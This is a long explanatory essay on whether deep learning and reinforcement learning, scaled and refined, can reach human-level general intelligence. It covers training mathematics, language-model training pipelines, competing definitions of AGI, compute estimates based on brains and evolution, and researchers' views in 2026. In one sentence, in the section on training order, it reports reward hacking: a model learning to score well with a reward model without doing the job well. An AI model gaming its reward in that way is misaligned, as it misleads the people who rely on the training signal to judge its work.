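# Whether deep learning and deep reinforcement learning can scale to human-level ability across domains

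## What the claim says and how such systems learn

Deep learning is a way of building computer systems that learn from examples. These systems consist of many layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. Training repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the system's error. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and reward, making actions followed by higher reward more likely. In deep RL, a deep network chooses the actions or estimates their value. Developers use some mixture of these methods to build the large language models behind today's chatbots and coding agents.

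The claim is that deep learning and deep reinforcement learning, refined and enlarged, could match capable people on nearly all kinds of task, including tasks that nobody trained the system to do. Such a system is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an algorithm that adjusts the strength of the connections between its units with experience, and *The New York Times* described it as the embryo of a computer that would one day walk, talk and be conscious. By 1971 most of the field had switched to hand-written rules, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer. Neural networks regained favor as computers and datasets grew. In 2012 one of them almost halved the error rate in a contest to recognize a thousand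 classes of object in photographs, according to *Deep Learning for AI*, a 2021 paper by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep networks.

### Three strengths of the claim

Arguments about the claim often go wrong because the two sides have different versions in mind. In the strongest version, adding computation and data to present methods is enough to reach human-level ability. In the middle version, scale is enough when combined with refinements, which are improvements in architecture, training or data that still leave ability coming from networks that learn by gradient from data or reward. In the weakest version, deep networks will be part of a human-level system, but a new principle is also needed.

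Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, comes close to the strongest version of the claim. In April 2026 Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, quoted him as saying that text models are "going to go to AGI". Transformer reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks existing techniques might get there "with some innovation", but sees a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, says that nobody will reach human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). Read literally, his statement denies only the strongest version, and many people who believe in scale plus refinements could agree with it.

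The version of the claim to test is the middle one, scale plus refinements. Almost nobody relies on scale alone. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for instance, reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that its new base model has knowledge, reasoning and coding ability comparable to the earlier V4-Pro base model despite having a third as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and credits a redesigned architecture and better data. The weakest version, that some principle is still missing, rules out very little until someone names the principle. The middle version implies that larger or better-built systems of the same kind will close every remaining gap with people, so a gap that persisted despite such improvements would count against it.

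### One unit, then many

A unit with two inputs computes

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, w₁ and w₂ the weights, b an adjustable constant called the bias, and f the simple function. A common choice of f leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. Take inputs (1, 2), weights (0.5, −0.25) and bias 0.1. The sum is 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.1, which is positive, so the output is 0.1.

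If the right answer was 1, the squared error is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. Training uses calculus to find the slope of the error with respect to each adjustable number, meaning how fast the error changes as that number changes. The slope is −1.8 for the first weight, −3.6 for the second and −1.8 for the bias. The second weight has the steepest slope because its input was larger. Gradient descent subtracts from each number its slope times a step size. With a step size of 0.05, the weights become (0.59, −0.07) and the bias becomes 0.19, which raises the output to 0.64 and reduces the squared error to about 0.13. Another step would bring the output to about 0.86. With a step size of 0.2, the first step would overshoot to 2.26 and increase the error, which is why training uses small steps.

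Training a deep network uses the same procedure with more bookkeeping. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, so a weight in the first layer affects the error only through the layers after it. The chain rule of calculus gives its slope as a product of the slopes along the way. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm, computes these products from the output backwards and reuses the shared parts, so a single backward sweep gives the slope for every weight in the network. This requires the computation to be differentiable, meaning that a tiny change in any weight changes the error at a definite rate. A hard rule such as "if the word is *bank*, fetch entry 7" is not differentiable, because a small change either has no effect or switches the result abruptly, which leaves no slope to follow. Bengio and colleagues believe that many layers help because each layer combines the features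 of the one before into more abstract ones. They point out that deep networks often generalize better than shallow ones with the same number of parameters, so size cannot be the whole explanation.

### Learning from reward

Unlike the unit above, an agent in reinforcement learning (RL) is not given a target. In each situation, or state, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. The agent's rule for choosing actions, called its policy, assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. Because no one tells the agent which action was right, it has to try things, a point that *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (Botvinick, Wang and colleagues, 2020) stresses. What it tries determines what it sees next.

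The policy-gradient rule turns such trials into weight changes. Write θ for the policy's parameters, π(a | s) for the probability it gives action a in state s, R for the reward and α for the step size. Then

θ ← θ + α · R · (slope of log π(a | s) with respect to θ)

In words: move the parameters in the direction that makes the action just taken more probable, and move them further the larger the reward.

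In a simple example of one learning step, a policy chooses between two buttons, A and B, and only A gives a reward of 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and its probability of choosing A, π(A), is 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is 0.5 when θ = 0. Suppose it samples A and receives the reward. The slope of log π(A) with respect to θ is 1 − π(A), or 0.5. With a step size of 1, θ moves from 0 to 0.5, and the probability of A rises to 0.62. If the policy had sampled B, the reward would have been 0 and θ would not have changed.

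That last fact is wasteful, since pressing B and getting nothing is informative too. A value function fixes this by estimating how much reward to expect from a given state onward. The rule then uses the reward minus that estimate in place of the raw reward. In the example, the expected reward at the start is 0.5, so pressing A now counts as +0.5 and pressing B as −0.5. Either one raises θ to 0.25, so the system learns from every trial.

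Value functions also help when reward comes late. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the early 1990s, estimated its chance of winning from each position. If the estimate rose from 0.6 to 0.7 after a move, the program used the difference of 0.1 as an error signal to correct the earlier estimate, without waiting for the game to end. TD-Gammon played at the level of top humans, but the same approach did poorly on other problems. Networks trained this way tended to collapse or stall, and Botvinick and colleagues date the breakthrough to 2013, when DQN learned to play classic Atari video games. DQN stored past experiences and replayed them in random order, which made the problem more like ordinary supervised learning. Deep RL has since produced superhuman play at chess and Go.

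### How current models combine the parts

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict very large amounts of existing text and other data. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the quantity that training maximizes as the average, over all the texts, of

log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + log P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …

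or the sum of the log-probabilities the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gave the true next token a probability of 0.25 adds −1.39 to the sum, and one that gave it 0.5 adds −0.69, so raising the sum means being less surprised by the text. DeepSeek used 45 trillion tokens to pretrain V4.1-Flash.

Bengio and colleagues argue for starting with pretraining because raw data carry much more information than labels or rewards. A label that picks one of a thousand categories carries at most about ten bits, and a reward only a few. Pretraining gives a language model a prediction target at every token, while RL often gives it one reward for a whole answer, which may be thousands of tokens long.

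Pretraining gives a network a lot of knowledge but doesn't train it to use that knowledge on request. Developers usually follow it with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then training on human preferences, then RL on checkable rewards. In the preference stage, annotators compare pairs of answers and say which is better. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and RL pushes the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. For checkable rewards, a program replaces the annotators by running tests on code or comparing an answer with the known one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the example of DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025 whose developers showed that rewards for correct format and correct answers could train long written-out reasoning without human preference data.

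That is the textbook order, but practice varies. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, developers of reasoning models and agents often skip the preference stage entirely. The open recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) puts it last, because a model can learn to score well with a reward model without doing the job well. Its stages therefore run from the rewards that are hardest to game to the one that is easiest. In *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), every RL stage mixes both kinds of reward, and all the stages together use only about 100,000 prompts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, then training a single model to reproduce what they do.

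DeepSeek says that the training of its newer V4.1-Flash after pretraining involved no algorithmic innovation, and that the substantive changes were all to the data, with more synthesized tasks, more environments and more attempts. This is roughly what someone who believes in scale plus refinements would predict. But it is one company's account of one model, and DeepSeek also concedes that the model trails much larger ones on scientific tasks that demand expert knowledge.

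Papers disagree about what RL can add to a pretrained model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes checkable rewards as a way to teach new capabilities. *What Broke & Why* calls RL "a sculptor, not a source", because it cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes. The arithmetic supports the second description, at least for any single step. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, and training samples eight attempts and scores each against the average of the eight, as a widely used method called GRPO does. Then 99% of the time all eight fail, every score equals the average, and the update is zero. If the success rate were one in ten, 57% of groups would contain a success. This is why *Rufus-Air* drops, in several stages, problems that the model never solves, along with those it nearly always solves.

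Each reinforcement learning update makes some rare attempts common, and these become the starting point for attempts that used to be rarer still. After enough rounds, a model may do things that the pretrained network would not have produced in any practical number of tries. The disagreement is therefore about whether a given skill can be reached through such a series of intermediate steps. In mathematics and programming, it plainly can. For work where no program can check the result, it is much less clear who would create these steps.

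### Where a refinement ends and a new idea begins

The middle version of the claim depends on the word "refinement", and people disagree about which inventions count as one. Attention is the oldest of three good test cases. It is the central operation of the transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all language models use. For each token, the network computes a query and compares it with a key for every earlier token. If the query matches two earlier tokens with scores 2 and 0, normalizing the scores (raising e to each and dividing by the total) gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and the layer passes on a blend of the two tokens' contents in those proportions. Because this lookup blends the tokens instead of picking one, it is differentiable, and ordinary gradient descent can train it.

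Attention is a refinement under the definition above, but Bengio and colleagues call it a "transformative addition" because it lets a network select which inputs to operate on and store information in a memory. A critic who complained in 2010 that networks had no such ability could fairly say that the complaint was correct and that attention was the missing idea.

Chain-of-thought is harder to classify as either a refinement or a new idea. A model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and RL strengthens the kinds of steps that lead to right answers. The network itself need not change, only the amount of computation it spends on each question. *DeepSeek-V4* describes this as "a new paradigm of test-time scaling". In 2021 Bengio, LeCun and Hinton listed tasks that need a deliberate sequence of steps among the weaknesses that scaling alone would not fix. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI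 released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. If chain-of-thought is a refinement, scale plus refinements overcame this weakness, but if it is a new idea, the 2021 diagnosis was right and the field has since found a solution. Nothing about the models themselves settles which description is correct.

The definition is harder to apply when memory is external to the network. Some memory is inside it, such as V4.1-Flash's lookup module, Engram, which has 196 billion parameters in addition to the main network's 552 billion. Because training sets those parameters, the module is clearly a refinement. Other memory belongs to the harness, the software around a model that passes it inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. The harness can have a large effect on performance. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether agents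 can work out unfamiliar environments without instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% on it with the test's standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. The model learned to use saved notes in training, but the notes themselves did not come from training. Counting such memory as a refinement seems right, but a critic would also be correct to say that the network has learned nothing, because its weights have not changed.

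The definition can also cause problems for the other side. LeCun's proposed alternative to language models, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, predicts a compressed summary of its input, whereas a language model predicts the next token. Its supporters present it as a departure, but it is still a deep network that learns from data, so if it succeeded, a defender of the middle version could claim to have been right. Either camp can relabel almost any success after the fact. Naming the doubtful changes in advance, and checking exactly what the author of each prediction said would not work, helps prevent this.

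### What "human-level" could mean

"Human-level across domains" is also poorly defined. After the release of Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and Brockman said much the same. Neither offered a definition, as AGI Society points out, and there is no generally accepted test that could have settled whether they were right. Three kinds of definition are common.

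Some definitions of AGI are economic. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Expert surveys use an older, related term, high-level machine intelligence, whose definition varies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes one that requires carrying out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) has a stricter one, which requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median expert in a 2023 survey gave even odds of meeting the stricter definition by 2047, and of the full automation of labor only by 2116. Machines that could do every task better and more cheaply might be expected to automate every job fairly soon, so the 69-year gap suggests that the answers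 depend a good deal on how the question is worded.

Cognitive definitions are based on abilities rather than the economic value of work. Hassabis wants a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", and in Business Standard's *Modern systems good but inconsistent* (2026) he adds that it should be consistent, so a system that wins medals at mathematics olympiads should not make mistakes in elementary mathematics. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard as the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, divided into ten abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence, each worth 10%. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. A system with that zero and full marks everywhere else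 would score 90%, even though it could not remember anything it was told last week. The definition deliberately leaves out physical skills, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their score does not predict automation. A model could therefore do well on either the economic or the cognitive definition and badly on the other.

The third family measures learning. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, proposed in 2019 that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the new task. On this view a long list of mastered tasks proves little, because a system could master each one with enough practice. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes the AI researcher Joscha Bach, who makes a similar point that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person and learned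 more from it. By that standard a model trained on 45 trillion tokens falls far short, whatever it can do. In the same article, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that AGI arrived several years ago. He treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general though barely articulate.

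All of these definitions measure systems against people, but *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that there is no definite human level to measure against, because people vary enormously by education, culture and access to tools, and each person is competent over a fairly narrow range. This is a sound objection to a mathematical definition. It is a weaker objection to a practical comparison, because examiners and employers regularly compare people with uneven abilities by first choosing a reference group. For reading an X-ray the group is radiologists, and for noticing that a glass will break on concrete it is nearly everyone. "Matching capable people on nearly all kinds of task, including tasks the system was not trained for" is a standard of this kind. It covers paid work and physical work as well as cognitive abilities, and its final clause draws on Chollet's idea that practiced skills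 are not enough. That clause is hard to check because outsiders seldom know what a company trained its model on.

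## The view that current methods, scaled and refined, are enough

In November 2016 Paul Christiano, who soon afterwards worked on AI safety at OpenAI, asked what would follow if researchers could build "prosaic" AGI, meaning a system that can replicate human behavior but is built without "qualitatively new ideas" about how intelligence works. In his sketch, a large neural network reproduces quick, intuitive human thought, and simple mechanisms such as attention and short- and long-term memory make up the rest of the architecture. Some variant of RL, probably combined with imitation of people, then trains the system to think at a human level.

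Christiano put the chance that current methods, scaled and refined, are enough at more than 10%, which he thought was high enough to persuade safety researchers to study the techniques they already had. He argued in part that someone in 1990, forced to write down a concrete way AGI might work, could easily have put 10–20% on the same cluster of ideas. Ten years later, his sketch of how AGI might work looks quite good. Attention became central to language models, harnesses now supply much of their memory, and RL on checkable rewards trains them to reason. Christiano did expect RL to be the main source of ability, whereas models turned out to get most of their knowledge from pretraining.

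Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent writer, made a bolder claim in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay on OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Intelligence, Branwen wrote, is "'just' simple neural units & learning algorithms applied to diverse experiences" at a scale that nobody could yet reach. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor, and could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, though it had been trained only to predict the next token. Branwen thought its design was obsolete and its training data poor, and found this encouraging because it left so much room for improvement. The essay falls between the strongest version of the claim and the middle one, because Branwen considered scale the key but saw many known flaws to fix along the way.

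### The argument in five premises

Put together, the case runs like this:

1. Human brains show that a large network of simple parts can have general intelligence.
2. A large enough artificial network can represent the functions that such a brain computes.
3. Training will find those functions, or others as good, if the data and rewards are rich enough.
4. General methods that use more computation have repeatedly beaten methods built around human knowledge.
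5. The gaps between deep networks and people have kept closing with scale and engineering, so the remaining ones will close too.

The premises about brains and representation show only that a solution exists. The argument depends on the premise that training will find it, and the two historical premises are the main evidence for this.

### What brains prove

The brain is an ordinary physical system that learned to do what people do, so it is physically possible for another system to do the same. This holds even if neurons don't work like the units in a deep network. Most critics accept this argument, but they object that a brain starts life with an inherited design, and that evolution's search for that design was vastly larger than any training run.

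Christiano addressed the objection in 2018. He described evolution as a search that tries random genomes, keeps the ones whose owners reproduce best, varies them a little and repeats. A computer could run the same kind of search, so he was willing to bet that existing techniques would produce general intelligence with enough computation. He estimated that this would take roughly 20 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more computation than the machine-learning experiments of the time. One of the largest of those experiments, the Go program AlphaGo Zero, took about 1.6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, according to an OpenAI estimate that Branwen quotes. That would put evolution's total around 10⁴³ operations. Ajeya Cotra used 10⁴¹ for evolution's total in a 2020 forecast for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

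Even that much computation might fail, because the natural world might be too complicated to simulate. Christiano replied that most of the complexity that mattered to our ancestors came from other organisms, which a simulated evolution would contain anyway. Human intelligence might also be a fluke that we observe only because it happened to us. Christiano cited octopuses as evidence against this. They are clever, although the last ancestor they share with us was a simple worm, so evolution produced considerable intelligence at least twice. This is good evidence that octopus-level intelligence was not a fluke, but much weaker evidence about the step from there to human intelligence, which evolution seems to have taken only once.

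Nobody can perform a training run of 10⁴³ operations, and a run of 10²⁷ would cover just under four of the twenty orders of magnitude. The argument from evolution shows that the methods would work in principle, but the practical case depends on engineers being able to skip most of the search.

In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Christiano described two analogies between human intelligence and machine learning. In one, evolution is the training run and a human being is the finished model. In the other, evolution is the engineer who designed the learning algorithm, and a single childhood is the training run. He uses both but thinks neither is great. The childhood analogy is far more encouraging because a childhood involves so little computation, but someone would still have to come up with the algorithm.

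The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which is at most 750 megabytes, and a brain has something like 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. The genome is therefore far too small to list the strength of each connection, so learning must set most of them, which fits the scaling view. But Christiano also guessed that the code for training a language model, compressed, takes only hundreds of thousands of bytes, against perhaps 100 million for a genome. Evolution's learning algorithm could then be hundreds of times more complicated than any that people have written. Dwarkesh Patel, the host, objected that only one or two percent of the genome codes for proteins, and that a fair count on the computer's side would include the programming language, the compilers and the operating system. Neither of them knew how much of the genome shapes the brain, so the comparison doesn't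 settle how much of the brain's structure is built in.

### Counting the brain's computation

One can put numbers on the childhood analogy by multiplying an estimate of the brain's operations per second by the number of seconds it spends learning, then comparing the result with the number of operations in a training run.

The brain's computation per second is hard to estimate. In 2020 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reviewed the estimates for Open Philanthropy. Some researchers count synapses and how often signals cross them, while others measure how much computation it takes to imitate a well-understood piece of the nervous system, such as the retina, and scale up. Carlsmith's main range for matching the brain was 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. He thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not enough, and that more than 10²¹ was unlikely to be needed. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so thirty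 years of learning would take about 10²⁴ operations at the middle figure, with a range of 10²² to 10²⁶.

GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, already close to the middle estimate of 10²⁴ for a human lifetime of learning. OpenAI never published a figure for GPT-4, but Patel used 2 × 10²⁵, twenty times the middle estimate. Yet GPT-4 scored only 27% on Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI. If a human lifetime of learning does take 10²⁴ operations, then matching that computation was clearly not enough to match human ability with the algorithms of 2023. If it takes 10²⁶, GPT-4 had only a fifth of the computation, and its low score is unsurprising. The estimate is too loose to predict when AGI will arrive, but it does answer the objection that our computers are too small.

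Christiano adjusts the figure by adding a penalty for worse learning. He once compared products of evolution with human-made counterparts, such as leaves with solar panels and muscles with motors. The natural version was typically about three orders of magnitude more efficient to run, and five or six more efficient in the energy needed to manufacture it. So it would not surprise him if brains were also three or four orders of magnitude more efficient at learning, which leads to a requirement of roughly 10²⁷ operations. He called that "not so far". He also called the exercise "pretty insane seeming", which is fair, because these comparisons are very weak evidence about learning algorithms, and the true penalty could be a factor of ten or ten million.

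Brains and language models also use their computation differently, which a single total does not show. Twenty years is about 630 million seconds. If a synapse carries one signal a second, and the timing of each signal conveys ten bits, it handles around 6 billion bits by adulthood. Christiano thought the parameters of a language model probably already handle more than that. A brain uses a lot of computation on a small amount of data, while a language model uses less computation on far more data, so he did not expect larger language models to have the same pattern of strengths as a brain.

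Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of forecasts based on biology, attacks the whole method in a passage that the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki reproduces. In 2006, Geoffrey Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov were just finding out how to train networks several layers deep. Yudkowsky argued that models like Cotra's imply that algorithms had become about 50 times more efficient since then. If so, anyone could match the deep learning of 2021 with techniques from before 2006 and 50 times the computing power, which he considered absurd. The objection is strong because some inventions do more than reduce the computing power a working method needs. Without the tricks that keep the error signal from fading on its way back through many layers, a very deep network barely trains, however long it runs. But these tricks count as refinements, so the objection weakens forecasts of when AI will reach human-level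 ability much more than it weakens the middle version of the claim, that refined methods will eventually reach it.

### From "can represent" to "training will find"

Around 1990 mathematicians proved that a network with a single layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range as closely as one likes, given enough units. The theorem guarantees that good weights exist but gives no way to find them, and the number of units required can be astronomically large. It therefore doesn't settle whether current methods can scale to human-level ability, though people sometimes cite it as if it did.

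A small example shows how wide the gap can be. Let f be the function from the previous section that turns negative numbers into zero, and let x₁ and x₂ be switches with the value 1 when on and 0 when off. Then

f(x₁ + x₂) − 2f(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

equals 1 when exactly one switch is on and 0 otherwise. Chain 29 copies of this and a small network can report whether an odd number of 30 switches is on.

Suppose those 30 switches are hidden among 100, and a network is trained on examples that show only the settings and whether the answer is odd or even. A tiny network could compute the answer with the right weights. But a network that has identified 29 of the 30 switches does no better than chance, because the last one flips the answer half the time. Gradient descent relies on small improvements, and here there are none until the network has identified all 30. In experiments, too, gradient training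 stalls on problems of this kind.

The same problem becomes easy if the examples also show the running tally after each relevant switch. Each step is then a comparison of two values, which a network learns quickly. Whether training finds a solution therefore depends heavily on whether the data contain the intermediate steps. Human writing is full of such steps, in forms such as worked proofs, bug reports, recipes, and arguments in which one person corrects another. "Rich enough data" in the third premise has to mean something like data that include these steps, and more data will not be enough if they are missing.

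Branwen argues that training finds general solutions when there is enough data. A big network contains a vast number of overlapping smaller ones, and with little data, those that memorize examples or rely on superficial patterns dominate because they learn fastest. But memorizing takes more space as the examples accumulate. For example, there are 10 billion pairs of numbers below 100,000, so a table of all their sums would fill a good part of GPT-3, while the rule for carrying digits takes the same small space however long the numbers are. Eventually, in Branwen's words, "the simplest 'arithmetic' model which accurately predicts the data just is arithmetic". Other researchers add that far more settings of the weights produce a simple function than a complicated one, so gradient descent is more likely to find a simple one.

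Some experiments fit this account. Agents trained by RL on a few hundred levels of a video game learned those levels and got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands of levels began to handle levels they had never seen. Only the variety of the training differed. Still, Branwen offers the explanation as a suggestion about questions that researchers "heavily debated", and wrote it after the successes it explains.

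It also implies that some abilities will come late. A model learns a general skill only if the skill improves its predictions, and in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) Branwen notes that reasoning only rarely helps to predict the next token, whereas facts help constantly. A model will therefore memorize a huge number of facts before reasoning becomes worth learning. Christiano raised a related worry in 2023, that predicting text is an excellent way to train a weak model but works steadily less well as the model improves. He thought a month-long job is harder still to learn from, because each attempt provides so little feedback for its length. In the worst case, he said, the cost of training grows in proportion to the length of the task. A month of work is about 160 hours, so learning from one attempt at it would cost 160 times as much as learning from one attempt at an hour-long task.

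So the third premise is a bet about particular kinds of work. No general argument shows that it must hold where neither the data nor a checkable reward supplies the intermediate steps.

### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes the best-known historical case for general methods. Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He argues that researchers tend to work as if the amount of available computation were fixed, in which case the only way to improve a program is to build in human knowledge. But computation keeps getting cheaper, so within a few years a method that can use more of it overtakes one that relies on expert knowledge.

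Sutton's examples come from several areas of AI. In 1997 a computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching enormous numbers of positions, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same happened in Go about twenty years later, once programmers combined search with learning from self-play. In the 1970s, speech recognition programs with built-in knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did more computation. In computer vision, deep networks replaced methods that looked for edges or hand-designed features.

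The pattern is real, but the winning systems relied on more human design than the summary suggests. The chess machine's programmers put a lot of hand-tuned chess knowledge into its scoring of positions. The winning vision networks applied the same small filter at every place in the image, which builds in the assumption that a cat looks the same in the left corner as in the right. People also designed attention. The history supports building in structure that stays useful as computation grows, which is compatible with the middle version of the claim but harder to square with the strongest one.

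Sutton's cases are also a biased sample. All of them come from fields with a clear score, such as games won or words correctly recognized, and a clear score is what lets a general method turn computation into progress. The lesson also doesn't help predict which general method will win. Branwen, rereading old papers in 2022, found many that proposed the right general idea, such as training one model on several kinds of data, but failed for lack of computation. Sutton has since become a critic of language models, so his essay is not an endorsement of current methods.

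### Have the gaps kept closing?

Predictions made in advance are a better test than a history of successes, which is easy to assemble afterwards. Branwen's 2022 essay lists many predictions for the following two years, and Branwen later recorded what had happened.

Some of Branwen's predictions did well. Branwen suggested that automated theorem proving might be close to a sudden takeoff, at a time when solving a single olympiad problem was news. Four years later, GPT-6 Astra has solved nearly all of the FrontierMath benchmark. Branwen also expected deep learning to displace older statistical methods on tabular data, and considers that prediction largely true.

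The predictions that did not work out are more informative. Branwen expected the largest vision models to become robust against adversarial examples (images altered slightly to fool a network) with no further research, but in 2025 marked this as not yet proven and the line of research as abandoned. Branwen also expected simpler networks to become competitive without attention, but in practice they remain distinctly inferior. Continual learning, the ability to keep learning after deployment without losing earlier abilities, was supposed to "just happen" as models trained on new experience. Branwen later noted that scaling research strongly supports this but that nobody uses it in practice yet. That is a generous assessment of Branwen's own prediction, because the gap remains until deployed systems have the ability.

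Another difficulty is that scale alone did not close the gaps. *AGI, ASI, A*I* (2026), a blog essay on whether the field already has all it needs, recalls that around the release of GPT-4 some researchers felt something more was needed. Reasoning models and the use of software tools came afterwards. The essay asks where the field would be now if everyone had declared three years earlier that nothing else was needed. Even if both advances count as refinements, the record supports only the expectation that researchers will keep finding improvements of about this size, which is a prediction about researchers as well as networks.

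### Who holds the view in 2026

Few prominent researchers now hold this view without qualification, though Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, comes close. The same essay quotes him as saying that if you "eyeball the rate at which these capabilities are increasing", it suggests getting there by 2026 or 2027. This is extrapolation without an explanation of why the remaining gaps should close, and 2026 is almost over. Demis Hassabis thinks a big idea or two may be missing, but he still devotes about half of Google DeepMind's effort to scaling. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, says in the essay that "it's hard to know what we need."

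In *My path to prosaic alignment and open questions*, Beren Millidge (2023), chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, expected near-term AGI to be an extremely large network pretrained on huge amounts of text and other data, then made generally capable by RL on a very wide set of tasks. Developers have since followed that approach closely, but it is still disputed whether it produces general capability or a very large number of specific skills.

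Millidge and Schulman appear in Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026) with Charlie O'Neill, who runs model training at the company Baseten. In September Patel asked them what the most likely technical reason would be if superintelligence had not transformed the world by 2036, assuming neither war nor a ban was to blame.

Millidge answered that the "true spark of generalization" might never come. Models would become extremely good at everything put into a benchmark or a training environment, but a gap between those and the real world would persist, and continual learning would stay unsolved. He thinks this unlikely, because RL already produces some generalization in practice. Schulman agreed with the scenario and described a cycle behind it. A new model comes out, people are amazed and call it AGI, and after a month or so of use it starts to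 feel dumb. Each model catches up with people in some areas, but work then stalls where the model's judgment is weakest or where it cannot check itself. This is why a model can write far more code than a person without making anyone 100 times more productive. Schulman would not guess how many more times the cycle will repeat.

O'Neill thought that whether current methods are enough depended on how far the present one, a transformer plus RL, falls short of the best learner that could run on a chip. Many people expect that once an AI is even 0.1% better than every human at AI research, running a million copies of it will overcome every other obstacle. If the present method is far from the best one, those copies might keep improving a method that could never be good enough.

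## The view that learning from an agent's own experience is what matters

David Silver and Rich Sutton agree with the makers of language models that general learning methods with plenty of computation beat hand-built knowledge, but disagree about what those methods should learn from. Silver and Sutton think an agent becomes intelligent by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting to get more reward. They think imitating people, as pretraining does, slows progress or at best helps only up to a point. Silver studied under Sutton and led RL research at DeepMind from 2013 until early 2026.

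### The reward hypothesis

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver and Sutton, with Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, proposed that all the abilities people associate with intelligence serve to maximize reward. One of their examples is a squirrel that is rewarded for avoiding hunger. To eat well all year, it has to tell nuts from pebbles, climb, remember where it buried its food, plan for winter and watch for thieves. Each ability develops because it helps the squirrel eat, and nobody has to set a separate goal for it. AI researchers usually set separate goals, such as recognizing objects for perception or predicting the next word for language. According to lecture slides from McGill University, where Precup teaches, this approach has led to great progress in specialized directions but great difficulty in combining the results.

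The hypothesis makes one claim about explanation and another about engineering. AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), a conversation with Sutton, introduces it as the idea that maximizing total reward may be enough to understand intelligence. Herbert Roitblat, writing in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), called the thesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless". That is a fair criticism of the explanatory claim, since one can describe any behavior as maximizing some reward. But Silver and his co-authors also conjectured that a powerful enough RL agent in a rich enough environment would in practice develop the abilities associated with intelligence. This claim is more interesting because it could turn out to be false.

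What an agent learns depends a lot on its environment. The same hungry squirrel, kept in a bare cage with a lever that drops food, will learn to press the lever. Silver and his co-authors also gave no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and in games agents have sometimes needed an enormous amount.

### Human data as a ceiling

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, used the hypothesis to argue against relying on human data. They argued that in mathematics, coding and science, developers had nearly used up the data that could still improve a strong model, and that this data does not contain new theorems or technologies. An agent trained on the reasoning and expert answers of 5,000 years ago, they suggested, might explain physical events by the spirits in things, and one trained on the answers of 300 years ago would reason like Newton. People got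 past each way of thinking by testing it against the world, which a system that only imitates them cannot do.

They made the same complaint about rewards. If an expert scores a cake recipe by reading it, the model can never learn a strange recipe that the expert wrongly dislikes. A grounded reward, in their terms, comes from the consequences of an action, such as a report from somebody who ate the cake. So people can supply grounded rewards, provided they judge the result rather than the plan.

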